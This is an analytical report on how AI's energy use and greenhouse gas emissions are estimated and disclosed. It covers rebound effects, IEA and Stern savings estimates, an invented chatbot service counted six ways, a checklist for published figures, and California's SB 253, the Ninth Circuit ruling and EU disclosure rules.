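Google is the usual example of a company whose efficiency and total footprint rose together. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) notes that Google's greenhouse gas emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Google attributed an earlier rise of 48% primarily to data centres' energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports both the fall in energy per Gemini prompt and Google's warning that AI's growing energy demand may make emissions harder to reduce.

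The fall in energy per prompt covers one year and a typical text prompt in one app, while the rise in emissions covers five years and the whole company, including search, video, cloud computing and its supply chain. Most of the rise came before the fall in energy per prompt. To work out the rebound for Gemini, an analyst would need the number of prompts and the mean energy per prompt in both years, and an estimate of how many prompts people would have sent if the service had not become more efficient.

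Similarly, electricity totals for the whole sector do not show how much of the growth in electricity use came from more requests, heavier requests or lower prices. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the energy per AI task was falling at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, these figures would mean at least 15 times as many tasks. But Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the mix moved towards video generation, reasoning and agents.

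A stronger test would compare customers whose price fell with similar customers whose price did not, and follow their total electricity use for a year or more. Providers have the records to do this, but Demirer and colleagues had only daily token counts from one marketplace.

### The IEA's estimate of AI's savings

AI can also change energy use outside data centres, for example by adjusting a building's heating or finding leaks in gas pipelines. In 2025 the IEA estimated that broad use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 (quoted in Axios, *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"*, 2025). It compared this with emissions from data centres' electricity, which IEA (2025) slides say could reach 500 Mt, or 1.5% of energy-related emissions. On these figures, AI would prevent about three times as much as all data centres emit.

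The 5% describes what could happen with widespread adoption, and is not a forecast. The IEA says that barriers stand in the way of this, and its 2026 report found that the energy sector was still not taking full advantage of AI, partly because the sector lacked data and digital skills. The estimate also excludes rebound, which the IEA's chart lists separately from the reductions. For example, the agency warns that autonomous cars could draw passengers away from public transport.

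These two assumptions can reverse the comparison. Data centres' 1.5% is 30% of the 5% saving, so there is a net reduction only if more than 30% of the estimated saving occurs. Masley cites a 2021 review by Brockway and colleagues that found a median economy-wide rebound of 50% to 60% for energy efficiency in general, and the table uses 55%.

| Adoption, compared with the IEA's assumption | Saving without rebound | Saving with 55% rebound |
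|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Half | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 1.3% | 0.6% |

With full adoption, the saving exceeds the 1.5% from data centres even after the rebound. With half the adoption, it exceeds 1.5% only if the rebound is below 40%. The calculation treats every saving as an efficiency gain, which is too pessimistic for some. Repairing a leaking pipeline, for instance, does not make driving or heating much cheaper.

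The IEA's 2026 report, as summarized by currentclimatedp, estimates that AI adoption in the power sector could save 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) by 2035, while faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%. If world demand stays close to its present level of around 650 exajoules a year, that growth would add 6 to 17 exajoules. The increase could cancel the saving, although job losses and efficiency gains elsewhere could reduce demand, according to the same summary.

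### Larger estimates and the kind of AI behind them

*Green and intelligent*, a 2025 study by Nicholas Stern and co-authors, finds that AI could cut emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 Mt of CO2e a year by 2035, as Masley reports, and that this would outweigh the emissions from AI's own power use. This is higher than the IEA's 5%, which is roughly 1,700 Mt, given that 500 Mt is 1.5%. The estimates differ partly because *Green and intelligent* includes changes in what people eat as well as power and transport, and much of the emissions from food does not come from energy.

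The estimate depends on AI being applied effectively in all three areas. For food, people would have to change their diets, which they may not do even if a better product is available. As with the IEA's figure, the comparison sets a potential benefit against AI power use that is already growing.

Masley uses these estimates to answer the worry about Jevons's paradox. He argues that growth in an industry's emissions harms the climate only if world emissions rise as a result. Making more solar panels, for example, increases factory emissions, but each panel prevents several times the emissions caused by making it. If AI also prevents more emissions than it causes, growth in its use could be good for the climate.

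The logic is sound for solar panels because every additional panel generates clean power, but AI is a mixture of products, and those that use the most energy are often not the ones that save it. Many of the savings in the IEA's estimate come from older forms of machine learning, such as models that forecast supply and demand to help grids use more wind and solar power. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings* reports that extending existing programmes of this kind to raise renewable use by 1% would cut emissions by 120 Mt by 2035, about 40% of what data centres are projected to emit.

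Most of the energy goes to generative AI, which produces text, images and video. In *Exploring the sustainable scaling of AI dilemma* (2025), Desroches, Chauvin and colleagues at the consultancy Capgemini Invent modelled a large company with 100 uses of AI, of which the 29 generative ones accounted for 99.9% of the energy. They calculated that a chat answer from the largest model used about 4,600 times as much energy as an older language-processing task.

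Its figure of 17.3 Wh for that answer is probably far too high, since the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured about 0.2 Wh of chip energy for an answer from a model of the same size. But even if all the generative AI in the example used a ninetieth of the modelled energy, it would still account for about 90% of the total. A company could therefore shut down its chatbots, keep the software that runs its heating, and retain nearly all the energy savings while using a small fraction of the electricity.

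Generative AI may produce savings of its own, for instance by helping engineers write control software or find better battery materials. Anyone who claims such savings has to estimate them separately from those of older software. The older software's savings cannot justify a new data centre for chatbots unless that software needs the data centre too.

Scaling up a small study can also inflate the total. Masley cites research in which AI cuts the energy use and emissions of US commercial buildings by 8% to 19% by 2050. He multiplies the lower figure by 26%, which he gives as commercial buildings' share of world emissions, and concludes that this application could cut the world total by at least 2%. Later in the same post, he gives 26% as the share for all buildings. The calculation therefore applies a result for US commercial buildings to all buildings worldwide, including homes.

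### A model in which AI raises energy use

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, include the growth in activity that AI might cause, and find that AI raises energy use in the US economy even before counting data centres. Their model lets AI reduce the energy per unit of a sector's output by a fraction *s* while raising its output by a fraction *g*:

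energy after ÷ energy before = (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*)

If the energy used per unit of output falls by a fraction *s* and output grows by a fraction *g*, total energy use stays the same when *g* = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). For example, a 25% increase in output cancels a 20% saving per unit.

They applied this to the energy in each sector that they judged AI could affect, about a third of the total for commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport. With full adoption, commercial buildings save 0.22 quads (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or 293 TWh), while industry uses 1.25 quads more and transport 1.12 more. The median estimate is a net increase of 2.16 quads, with a 90% range from 0.52 to 4.12. For comparison, US data centres used about 0.6 quads in 2023.

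Whether the model shows a sector's energy use rising or falling depends largely on the number assumed for how strongly demand responds to lower costs. The model multiplies growth in output by this number, and energy use rises once the number passes a threshold somewhere between 0.74 and 1.21. He and colleagues assumed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. They report that industry and transport used more energy in over 99% of their simulations, but caution that this is not a probability, because the ranges came from studies of other technologies. No estimates of rebound specific to AI exist for these sectors.

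The model also shows how easily an analyst can mistake a rebound rate for growth in output. If AI cuts energy use per unit of output by 20%, a 50% rebound means that growth in output cancels half of the saving. Output rises by 12.5%, and total energy use falls by 10%. An analyst who treated the 50% as growth in output would instead calculate a 20% increase in energy use. When He and colleagues converted published rebound rates into growth in output, their estimated increase in energy use halved to 1.08 quads.

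The study by He and colleagues gives a plausible reason to watch energy use in freight and manufacturing as closely as in offices. It is not evidence that AI has raised energy use in freight and manufacturing, since less than 1% of the work in these sectors involved AI in the study's data.

### Assessing a single claim under ITU-T L.1480

Recommendation L.1480, published by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, sets out a method for assessing how a digital product changes emissions in other sectors. The assessor compares what happens with the product to a reference scenario, which is what would most likely happen without it. The assessor considers three groups of effects. First-order effects are the emissions from making, running and disposing of the product. Second-order effects are the changes that follow from using it, such as lower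 heating bills. Higher-order effects include rebound and longer-term changes in behaviour.

Suppose a building emits 1,000 tonnes a year, and an AI control system cuts this to 880 tonnes. The seller claims a saving of 120 tonnes. The owner had been about to install ordinary timers, which would have cut emissions to 950 tonnes. Running the AI emits 10 tonnes, and because heating is now cheaper, the owner keeps the building open for longer, which adds 20 tonnes to the 880.

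| Step | Saving that remains |
|---|---|
| Seller's comparison of before and after | 120 t |
| Comparison with the timers | 70 t |
| Minus the AI's own emissions | 60 t |
| Minus the effect of longer opening hours | 40 t |

Correcting the reference scenario changes the estimated saving most, and counting the AI's own emissions changes it least. A seller who disclosed the AI's energy use in detail but compared the building only with its own past performance would still overstate the saving nearly threefold.

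The reference scenario is harder to define when AI creates a new activity. Plociennik, Watjanatepin and colleagues (2025), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, give the example of people who generate images with AI. Many would not have commissioned an artist, so a comparison with an artist's emissions would credit the AI with avoiding emissions from work that nobody would have done. The team considers consequential assessment the better approach for such effects, but not yet mature enough for practical use.

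Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, summarises a chapter written with Eric Masanet that recommends measuring energy use and costs before and after companies introduce AI. They say nobody can know in advance whether AI will increase or decrease net energy use in the long term. Measurements would help, especially if researchers also took them at similar sites without AI, because a drop in energy use caused by a mild winter could otherwise be mistaken for a saving from AI.

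### AI that increases oil and gas output

The same method applies to uses of AI that raise emissions. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that lower extraction costs can increase demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them. Luccioni and colleagues cite a deal in which Microsoft's technology was to help Exxon Mobil expand production in Texas and New Mexico by 50,000 barrels a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the resulting emissions, which the company's carbon accounts did not include, could be several times the amount of carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year.

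Burning 50,000 barrels of oil a day would emit about 7.8 Mt of CO2 a year, at roughly 0.43 tonnes per barrel. That is close to Microsoft's total location-based emissions of 8.1 Mt in 2023. It is an upper estimate of the emissions the deal would cause, because some of the extra oil would replace oil from other producers, and Exxon might have expanded anyway with other software. If other producers cut their output by half of the increase, the net effect would be about 3.9 Mt, ignoring differences in emissions per barrel between producers.

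Technology companies and their critics should count savings and emissions by the same rule. A company that credits its AI with all the fuel its customers save, without subtracting what they would have saved anyway, has no grounds to object when critics attribute all 7.8 Mt to the deal. If it subtracts what would have happened anyway from the oil figure, it must do the same for the savings.

### What a claim of net benefit must state

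A claim that AI prevents more emissions than it causes needs to state at least the following:

1. Which AI system produces the saving, and whether it is generative AI or older machine learning.
2. What users would have done without it, including improvements they were already planning.
3. How many users or sites the estimate assumes, by what year, and how many use the system now.
4. Whether the saving per user comes from measurements or a model, and from what kind of site.
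5. The emissions of the AI itself, with the equipment, training and electricity factor that the figure includes.
6. Which kinds of rebound the estimate includes, at what rate, and the result without them.
7. Any uses of the same technology that raise emissions, if the claim is about a whole company or about AI in general.
8. Who else counts the same reduction, such as the customer whose fuel bill fell.

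## One AI service counted in six ways

An invented chatbot service shows how the accounting choices combine. It answers a billion prompts a day, the volume OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in December 2024, according to Bahi. The developer retires the model after one year. Some of the inputs are real Google figures and others are assumptions, so the totals do not describe any actual service. The illustrative inputs are:

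- Use: 365 billion prompts in the year (assumed).
- Serving energy: 0.10 Wh per prompt for the chips in the most efficient data centres, or 0.24 Wh for all equipment in all data centres (Google, May 2025).
- Final training run: 97 GWh (calculated earlier for 10²⁶ operations).
- Other development: 194 GWh, twice the final run (assumed).
- Emissions per kilowatt-hour: 135 grams market-based or 366 grams location-based (Google, 2023), and 400 grams for gas plants (assumed).

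The calculation treats 0.24 Wh as a mean, but Google published it as a median, and the mean is probably higher. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) compares the mean and median number of tokens for short chats, document-heavy chats and code completions. The means are 1.3 to 1.8 times the medians. If energy were skewed to the same degree, serving the invented chatbot would take 114 to 160 GWh a year instead of 87.6.

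| Case | What it counts | Electricity | Per prompt | Emissions (thousand tonnes, kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips at the most efficient sites, market-based | 36.5 GWh | 0.10 Wh | 4.9 |
| 2 | All serving equipment and sites, market-based | 87.6 GWh | 0.24 Wh | 11.8 |
| 3 | The same, location-based | 87.6 GWh | 0.24 Wh | 32 |
| 4 | Case 3 plus the final training run | 185 GWh | 0.51 Wh | 68 |
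| 5 | Case 4 plus all other development | 379 GWh | 1.04 Wh | 139 |
| 6 | The change caused by creating and running the service | 379 GWh | 1.04 Wh | About 152 with gas, near zero with equal new clean supply |

Case 6 includes development because the decision is whether to create the service. If the model already exists and the company is deciding whether to run it for a year, only the 87.6 GWh for serving counts, and gas plants would emit 35 kt to supply it.

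When gas plants meet the demand in case 6, its total is similar to case 5's only because Google's average of 366 grams happens to be close to the 400 grams from a gas plant. On a grid that averages 160 grams, case 5 would fall to 61 kt, while case 6 would stay at 152 kt with gas.

### Which choice matters most

The total in case 5 is 28 times the total in case 1. Including all development has the largest effect, multiplying the total by 4.3. Switching from market-based to location-based emissions multiplies it by 2.7, and counting all serving equipment and sites multiplies it by 2.4. The choice of question can have an even larger effect, reducing the total from 152 kt to almost nothing.

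The ranking changes with how much people use the model and how long it stays in service.

| | Original example | Ten times the use | Two-year model life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all serving equipment and sites | × 2.4 | × 2.4 | × 2.4 |
| Using location-based emissions | × 2.7 | × 2.7 | × 2.7 |
| Adding all development | × 4.3 | × 1.3 | × 2.7 |
| Case 5, energy per prompt | 1.04 Wh | 0.32 Wh | 0.64 Wh |
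| Case 5, emissions per year | 139 kt | 427 kt | 85 kt |

Counting development changes the estimate less than either of the other choices when use is ten times higher, and about as much as the choice of emissions factor when the life is two years. The 85 kt a year for the two-year case spreads development evenly over both years. A company inventory that counted development when it happened would show 139 kt in the first year and 32 kt in the second.

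The order of the steps also affects how important the equipment looks. Moving from 0.10 to 0.24 Wh multiplies serving energy by 2.4 but raises a total that already includes development by only 16%. The emissions factor has the same proportional effect in any order if training and serving use equally clean electricity.

The assumption that other development used twice as much energy as the final run is probably too low. Llopis-Garcia cites estimates by Epoch AI that final runs took 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with a third in the invented example. Applying the highest and lowest of these shares would raise case 5 to between 189 and 402 kt. This range may be too high for one model, because a company's research also serves its other models.

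None of the six cases includes embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware. If these were 20% of the total, including them would multiply any case by 1.25, raising case 5 to 173 kt. This effect is smaller than that of any other choice. However, using a fixed percentage is inconsistent, because it would assign 3 kt to hardware in case 2 and 8 kt in case 3, which use the same machines.

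Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* by estimating hardware emissions directly. For five generations of Google's AI chips, embodied emissions are 20–26% of the market-based total and 9–11% of the location-based total. The 20% assumption therefore suits case 2 but is about twice as high as it should be for case 3. Keeping hardware at 3 kt in both cases would bring case 3 to 35 kt, with hardware at 8% of the total.

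### Two true figures for the same service

The company could say that its chips use 0.10 Wh per prompt and that the service emits 4.9 kt a year. A critic could say that each prompt takes 1.04 Wh and that the service emits 139 kt. Both would be quoting the table correctly, but each case answers a different question:

1. What emissions remain from the chips' electricity at the most efficient sites, after credit for clean-power purchases?
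2. What would the company report for the electricity used to serve prompts, under the market-based method?
3. What share of the local grids' emissions belongs to serving prompts?
4. What is that share if it also includes the final training run?
5. What is it if it includes everything done to develop the model?
6. How would total emissions differ if the company had never created the service?

The best estimate from these inputs is that one more prompt uses 0.24 Wh and adds about 0.1 grams of emissions if gas supplies the electricity. This excludes training because the developer has already trained the model. For a user deciding whether to send one more prompt, the critic's 1.04 Wh is too high, at more than four times this estimate, and the company's 0.10 Wh is too low, at less than half of it.

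The company and the critic could also report opposite trends, the company by citing energy per prompt and the critic by citing total electricity. If use grew tenfold with no change in efficiency, energy per prompt in case 5 would fall by 69%, from 1.04 to 0.32 Wh, because the same development energy would be spread over more prompts. Total electricity would triple, from 379 to 1,167 GWh.

### A checklist for published figures

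A reader can often detect an omission from the wording of a figure or from simple arithmetic.

| What to check | Sign of an omission | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share or change | The claim is that AI "causes" or "saves" emissions, with no description of what would have happened otherwise | 152 kt or near zero |
| Type of average | The figure is for a "typical" or "median" prompt, with no mean | Serving energy perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times higher |
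| Equipment and sites | The energy comes from a chip test, or the source does not mention PUE and idle machines | × 2.4 |
| Training | The figure is per prompt, but the source gives no number of prompts over which it spread training | × 4.3 |
| Emissions factor | Emissions divided by electricity are far below the local grid average | × 2.7 |
| Hardware | Emissions divided by electricity exactly equal the stated electricity factor | × 1.25 |
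| Dates | The energy and the emissions factor come from different years | Case 2 falls from 11.8 to 8.2 kt with Google's 2024 factor |

The invented example fails the last check, since it combines energy measured in 2025 with emissions factors from 2023.

Dividing emissions by electricity use is a useful test, but the emissions figure can cover more than electricity. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* divides Google's 0.03 grams per prompt by 0.24 Wh and calls the result, 125 grams per kilowatt-hour, the implied grid intensity. That is higher than the 94 grams per kilowatt-hour that Elsworth and colleagues used for electricity, because the 0.03 grams also includes emissions from hardware and Google's own direct emissions.

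Many estimates omit some equipment. Among 132 published energy estimates in Bahi's database, 127 count the chips and 112 the host computers, but only one fully counts idle machines. Seven cover chips, hosts, idle machines and overhead together. Five state no boundary. These counts describe individual estimates better than they describe common practice among researchers, because a single study supplied 91 of the database's 134 entries.

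### What $100,000 of AI emits

Estimates for a customer who buys AI services show a similar spread. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, an August 2026 framework whose lead author works at the carbon-accounting company Watershed, works through an example in which a firm spends $100,000 on 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens.

| Method | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Spending multiplied by an average for data processing and hosting, 0.134 kg per dollar | 13.4 |
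| All tokens at one energy rate, with the US average grid | 9.1 |
| Separate rates for input and output tokens, with a regional grid | 5.4 location-based, 3.7 market-based |
| Google's published figures as a stand-in for the provider's | 4.5 location-based, 3.2 market-based |

The spending method gives the highest result here because frontier models cost more per unit of electricity than ordinary hosting. According to the framework, the method could instead underestimate emissions if a provider subsidised its prices or used a dirtier grid. The framework ranks the last method as the most precise, but 1.8 of the 3.2 tonnes comes from an assumed share of training emissions.

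The third method also counts data-centre overhead twice. The framework derives its separate token rates from Google's 0.24 Wh, which already includes overhead, and then multiplies them by a PUE of 1.45. This double counting adds about 1.1 tonnes to the location-based result.

Llopis-Garcia's method gives lower results for the same tokens. It bases serving energy on tests of open models and counts an input token as 0.3 of an output token. For a data centre in Virginia, its factors give about 0.5 tonnes for a mid-sized model and 2.0 tonnes for a frontier model. The framework took its prices from Claude Sonnet, which Llopis-Garcia would class as mid-sized, so the lower figure applies, and the results for one purchase now range from 0.5 to 13.4 tonnes.

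The lowest result is probably too low. Llopis-Garcia assumes that providers run their machines as efficiently as possible while still answering at interactive speed. Published energy estimates that could describe a mid-sized model are 2.4 to 7.2 times higher than those from Llopis-Garcia's method.

### What the framework asks providers to disclose

The framework proposes a table of 15 items for providers to publish, ranked by priority:

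- Essential: the model family, energy per thousand tokens, operational emissions per million tokens under both accounting methods, and the region where the model runs.
- Important: separate energy figures for input and output, training emissions per million tokens, the share of on-site generation, PUE, the period measured, and an expiry date for the data.
- Optional: hardware emissions, the version of the method, third-party assurance, and on-site water use.

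These items would resolve several of the checks. A reader given emissions under both accounting methods could tell case 2 from case 3. Dividing total energy by total tokens gives a mean rate per token, which avoids the problem with Google's median. The framework also includes on-site generation and an expiry date, which are useful additions to the checklist.

The table has no item for which equipment the energy figure covers. The framework defines a boundary elsewhere that includes host computers and idle machines, but a provider could omit the version of the method it followed, since that item is optional. The training item is a single number per million tokens. The framework recommends, but does not require, that providers explain how they calculated it, so a reader might not know whether it covers only the final run, as in case 4, or all development, as in case 5. The table also has no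 item for a marginal emissions rate, so to estimate case 6, an analyst would have to use the region to find a suitable rate.

The framework gives energy for serving a higher priority than energy for training for three reasons. Training is expected to be a small share of the energy used by heavily used models, customers can do little about training that has already happened, and providers consider information about training more sensitive. The first reason holds for the invented service at ten billion prompts a day, when development uses 25% of its electricity. At one billion a day, development uses 77%, so a provider that published only the essential items would leave out most of the electricity used to create and run the service.

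## Writing disclosure rules that fix the accounting choices

A company that publishes energy figures voluntarily can choose the accounting that suits it. A law can limit that choice by specifying who reports, what they count, which method they use and who sees the result. California and the European Union have gone furthest, but a developer can follow their rules without the public being able to tell how much electricity its models use.

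### California's SB 253

California's SB 253, signed in October 2023, requires US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. It applies to both private and listed companies, and to emissions outside California. The number of companies covered is uncertain. The court opinion discussed below estimates 1,971, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), while Marketplace's *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions* (2026) gives about 2,500.

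Companies must follow the GHG Protocol, have an independent party check their figures, and report to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The law makes the reports public. Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update* reports that CARB moved the first deadline, for Scopes 1 and 2, from August 10 to November 10, 2026. CARB's regulation took effect on October 12, only four weeks before the new deadline, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026).

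The first reports may be incomplete. In an earlier enforcement notice, CARB said that in 2026 it would accept reports of whatever Scope 1 and 2 emissions a company could calculate from information it already had or was already collecting. A young company with few records could therefore report less than an established one with the same emissions. Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

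The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to overturn SB 253 and a companion law, SB 261, which requires companies to report how climate change threatens their finances. They argue that both laws violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. On November 9, 2026, the day before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court blocked the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 while the case continues, finding them likely unconstitutional. It let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead.

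The result depended on whether the court regarded each disclosure as commercial speech. A state may compel commercial speech if doing so directly advances a substantial public interest. To compel other speech, the state must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It also accepted studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Total emissions fell by the same amount only if companies did not move the activity to suppliers, whose emissions count as Scope 3.

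The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns what the majority called "diffuse third-party conduct". According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that suppliers hold the data, so a company must either collect it from them or rely on industry averages. It found neither option accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. California had also submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The court largely accepted the Chamber's argument at the hearing, which the law firm King & Spalding summarises as an objection to making companies answer for others' emissions.

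SB 261 failed because it asks for predictions and judgements about matters such as future legislation, rather than facts about past emissions.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with only part of the outcome and dissented from the rest.

The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If the court decides it can't, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports too. Either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, with petitions due around November 23, and the Supreme Court could eventually take it. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated on November 23, lists nothing after the ruling. Morrison Foerster says California's legislature may propose a similar law in 2027.

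### Rented data centres

The ruling matters more for AI developers than for most companies because AI developers rent so much of their computing. *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic might class most of their emissions as Scope 3. Whether they may do so depends on the type of contract and on a choice that the GHG Protocol leaves to them.

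A developer that buys computing by the hour from a cloud company is buying a service, so the electricity falls in the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3. A developer that leases a whole data centre can choose between two approaches. Under operational control, it reports emissions from the sites it runs, including the leased one. Under financial control, it can leave out a site it holds on an ordinary operating lease.

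Suppose a developer uses 10 TWh a year on a grid that emits 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. It uses 1 TWh in its own data centre, 3 TWh in one it leases and runs, and 6 TWh through cloud services.

| Arrangement | Location-based emissions | In the developer's Scope 2, operational control | In the developer's Scope 2, financial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | 0.35 Mt | 0.35 Mt | 0.35 Mt |
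| Leased data centre | 1.05 Mt | 1.05 Mt | 0 |
| Cloud services | 2.10 Mt | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.50 Mt | 1.40 Mt | 0.35 Mt |

The developer could report either 40% or 10% of the emissions from its electricity and follow the GHG Protocol in either case. Without Scope 3 reports, readers would not see the remaining emissions attributed to the developer.

The 2.10 Mt from cloud services should still appear in the cloud companies' reports, combined with their other customers' emissions. The 1.05 Mt from the leased site could be missing from every report. This could happen if the landlord uses operational control and puts these emissions in its Scope 3 because the tenant runs the site, while the tenant uses financial control and puts them in its own Scope 3 because the landlord owns the site. In that case, with Scope 3 reporting blocked, neither company would have to report them to California.

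Emissions from gas turbines can be equally hard to trace to the developer that uses the power. Anthropic pays billions of dollars for computing at the Colossus data centres near Memphis, which SpaceX's AI business powers with gas turbines. If SpaceX owns the turbines, their emissions count towards its Scope 1. If Anthropic treats the computing as a purchased service, its Scope 1 and 2 report would include none of those emissions.

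The court's description of Scope 3 fits this situation poorly. Emissions from a data centre that runs one developer's models under a long contract are hardly "diffuse", and the developer decides how much work the machines do. The developer could also get meter readings from a few landlords rather than thousands of suppliers. A narrower law that covered only electricity for rented computing might therefore survive where the general Scope 3 requirement did not, though no court has considered one.

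### What AI developers have reported

Before the California deadline, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its emissions. Raimonde and Maxwell reported in August 2026 that the two companies also had no net-zero pledges or sustainability reports, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had emissions reports and net-zero goals. Anthropic told the reporters it was working with the carbon-accounting company Watershed to comply with SB 253, OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners, and SpaceX did not respond.

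On November 20, ten days after the deadline passed, Worland (2026) wrote in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic was relying on gas for its planned data centres but still saying little about the climate implications. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and spreading AI's benefits, but none of them is about energy or emissions.

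The large technology companies have been reporting for longer, but readers cannot answer the question from their reports either. Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that the reports have no line for AI, so readers cannot separate it from video streaming or office software. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so their company totals would be much closer to a figure for AI alone if those totals included rented computing.

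Outside groups have tried to estimate what companies don't disclose. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) used Anthropic's computing contracts to estimate that the company could emit 32 Mt of CO2 in 2028, twice Amazon's location-based total for 2023. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, 32 Mt corresponds to 80 TWh, about as much as the Harvard team estimated for 403 of the largest US data centres combined in the year to April 2025. Anthropic would reach that level only if its suppliers finished the sites on time and it used them heavily. The company could confirm or correct such an estimate by publishing its electricity use.

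### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Annex XI). A developer that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing systemic risk.

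The Act does not specify whether a model's energy consumption includes inference. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 to help developers comply partly answers this in its documentation form. The form asks for training energy in megawatt-hours, but for inference it asks only for the amount of computation needed for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware used. Inference energy does depend on things other than the model, as the form explains, but leaving it out lets a developer complete the form without disclosing the electricity it uses to serve customers.

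Signing the code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the form. Annex XI binds them all, but companies that did not sign the code can choose another way to document their energy use.

The public does not see these figures. Developers give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A separate annex lists what they must tell businesses that build products on their models, and it does not include energy. The Act therefore does not help a European company estimate the emissions of the AI it buys. The main change in 2026 was in enforcement. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August.

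Data centres report under a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive. Owners and operators whose computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts of power must report their total energy use, water use, reused waste heat and renewable energy to a European database each year. The Commission uses this data to calculate PUE and similar indicators. The energy figures include inference, because the meters record all the electricity a site uses, but they do not separate AI from other work. The Commission publishes national and EU totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

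People outside government therefore can't combine the records that the two laws produce. One set links energy to a model but leaves out the model's daily use, which the other set covers without showing which model was used.

A third EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, applies to whole companies and covers Scope 3 emissions. Raimonde and Maxwell expect it to require OpenAI and Anthropic to report all their emissions by 2029. That would fill much of the gap left by the California ruling, but the EU has already narrowed the directive and postponed its deadlines.

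| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it | What remains invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, after the ruling | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in California | Scope 1 and 2 emissions under the GHG Protocol | The public | Rented computing classed as Scope 3; AI's share of a mixed business |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open ones | Known or estimated energy of the model | Authorities, on request | Electricity for serving customers, under the code's form |
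| Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of 500 kW or more | Metered energy, water, heat and renewables | Authorities; the public sees totals by country | Individual sites, AI's share and the models served |
| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Large companies, in stages | Scopes 1, 2 and 3 | The public | Individual models and services |

### Other measures

US federal agencies are moving away from disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in court, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to end federal greenhouse gas reporting, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The EPA's programme covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. A gas plant that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour reaches that threshold at an average output of only 7 megawatts, so the programme would cover most gas plants built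 to power large data centres. Ending it would remove one of the few public records of emissions from individual sites.

A separate EPA proposal, from August 2026, concerns air pollution that harms health. Facilities classed as minor polluters must currently disclose their emissions to the public through state agencies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The EPA wants to make data centre pollution disclosure optional* that the proposal would let state and local officials decide whether to require this disclosure. Large data centres can count as minor polluters because operators often get a separate permit for each generator or turbine, so that none crosses the threshold for stricter review.

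Northern Virginia's data centres have about 10,500 diesel generators, totalling nearly 27 GW of capacity. Stanciuc cites an analysis by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which found that Amazon's permits there would let its generators release up to 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Generators that run only in power cuts and tests would emit far less than this legal limit, and residents need the disclosures to find out the actual emissions.

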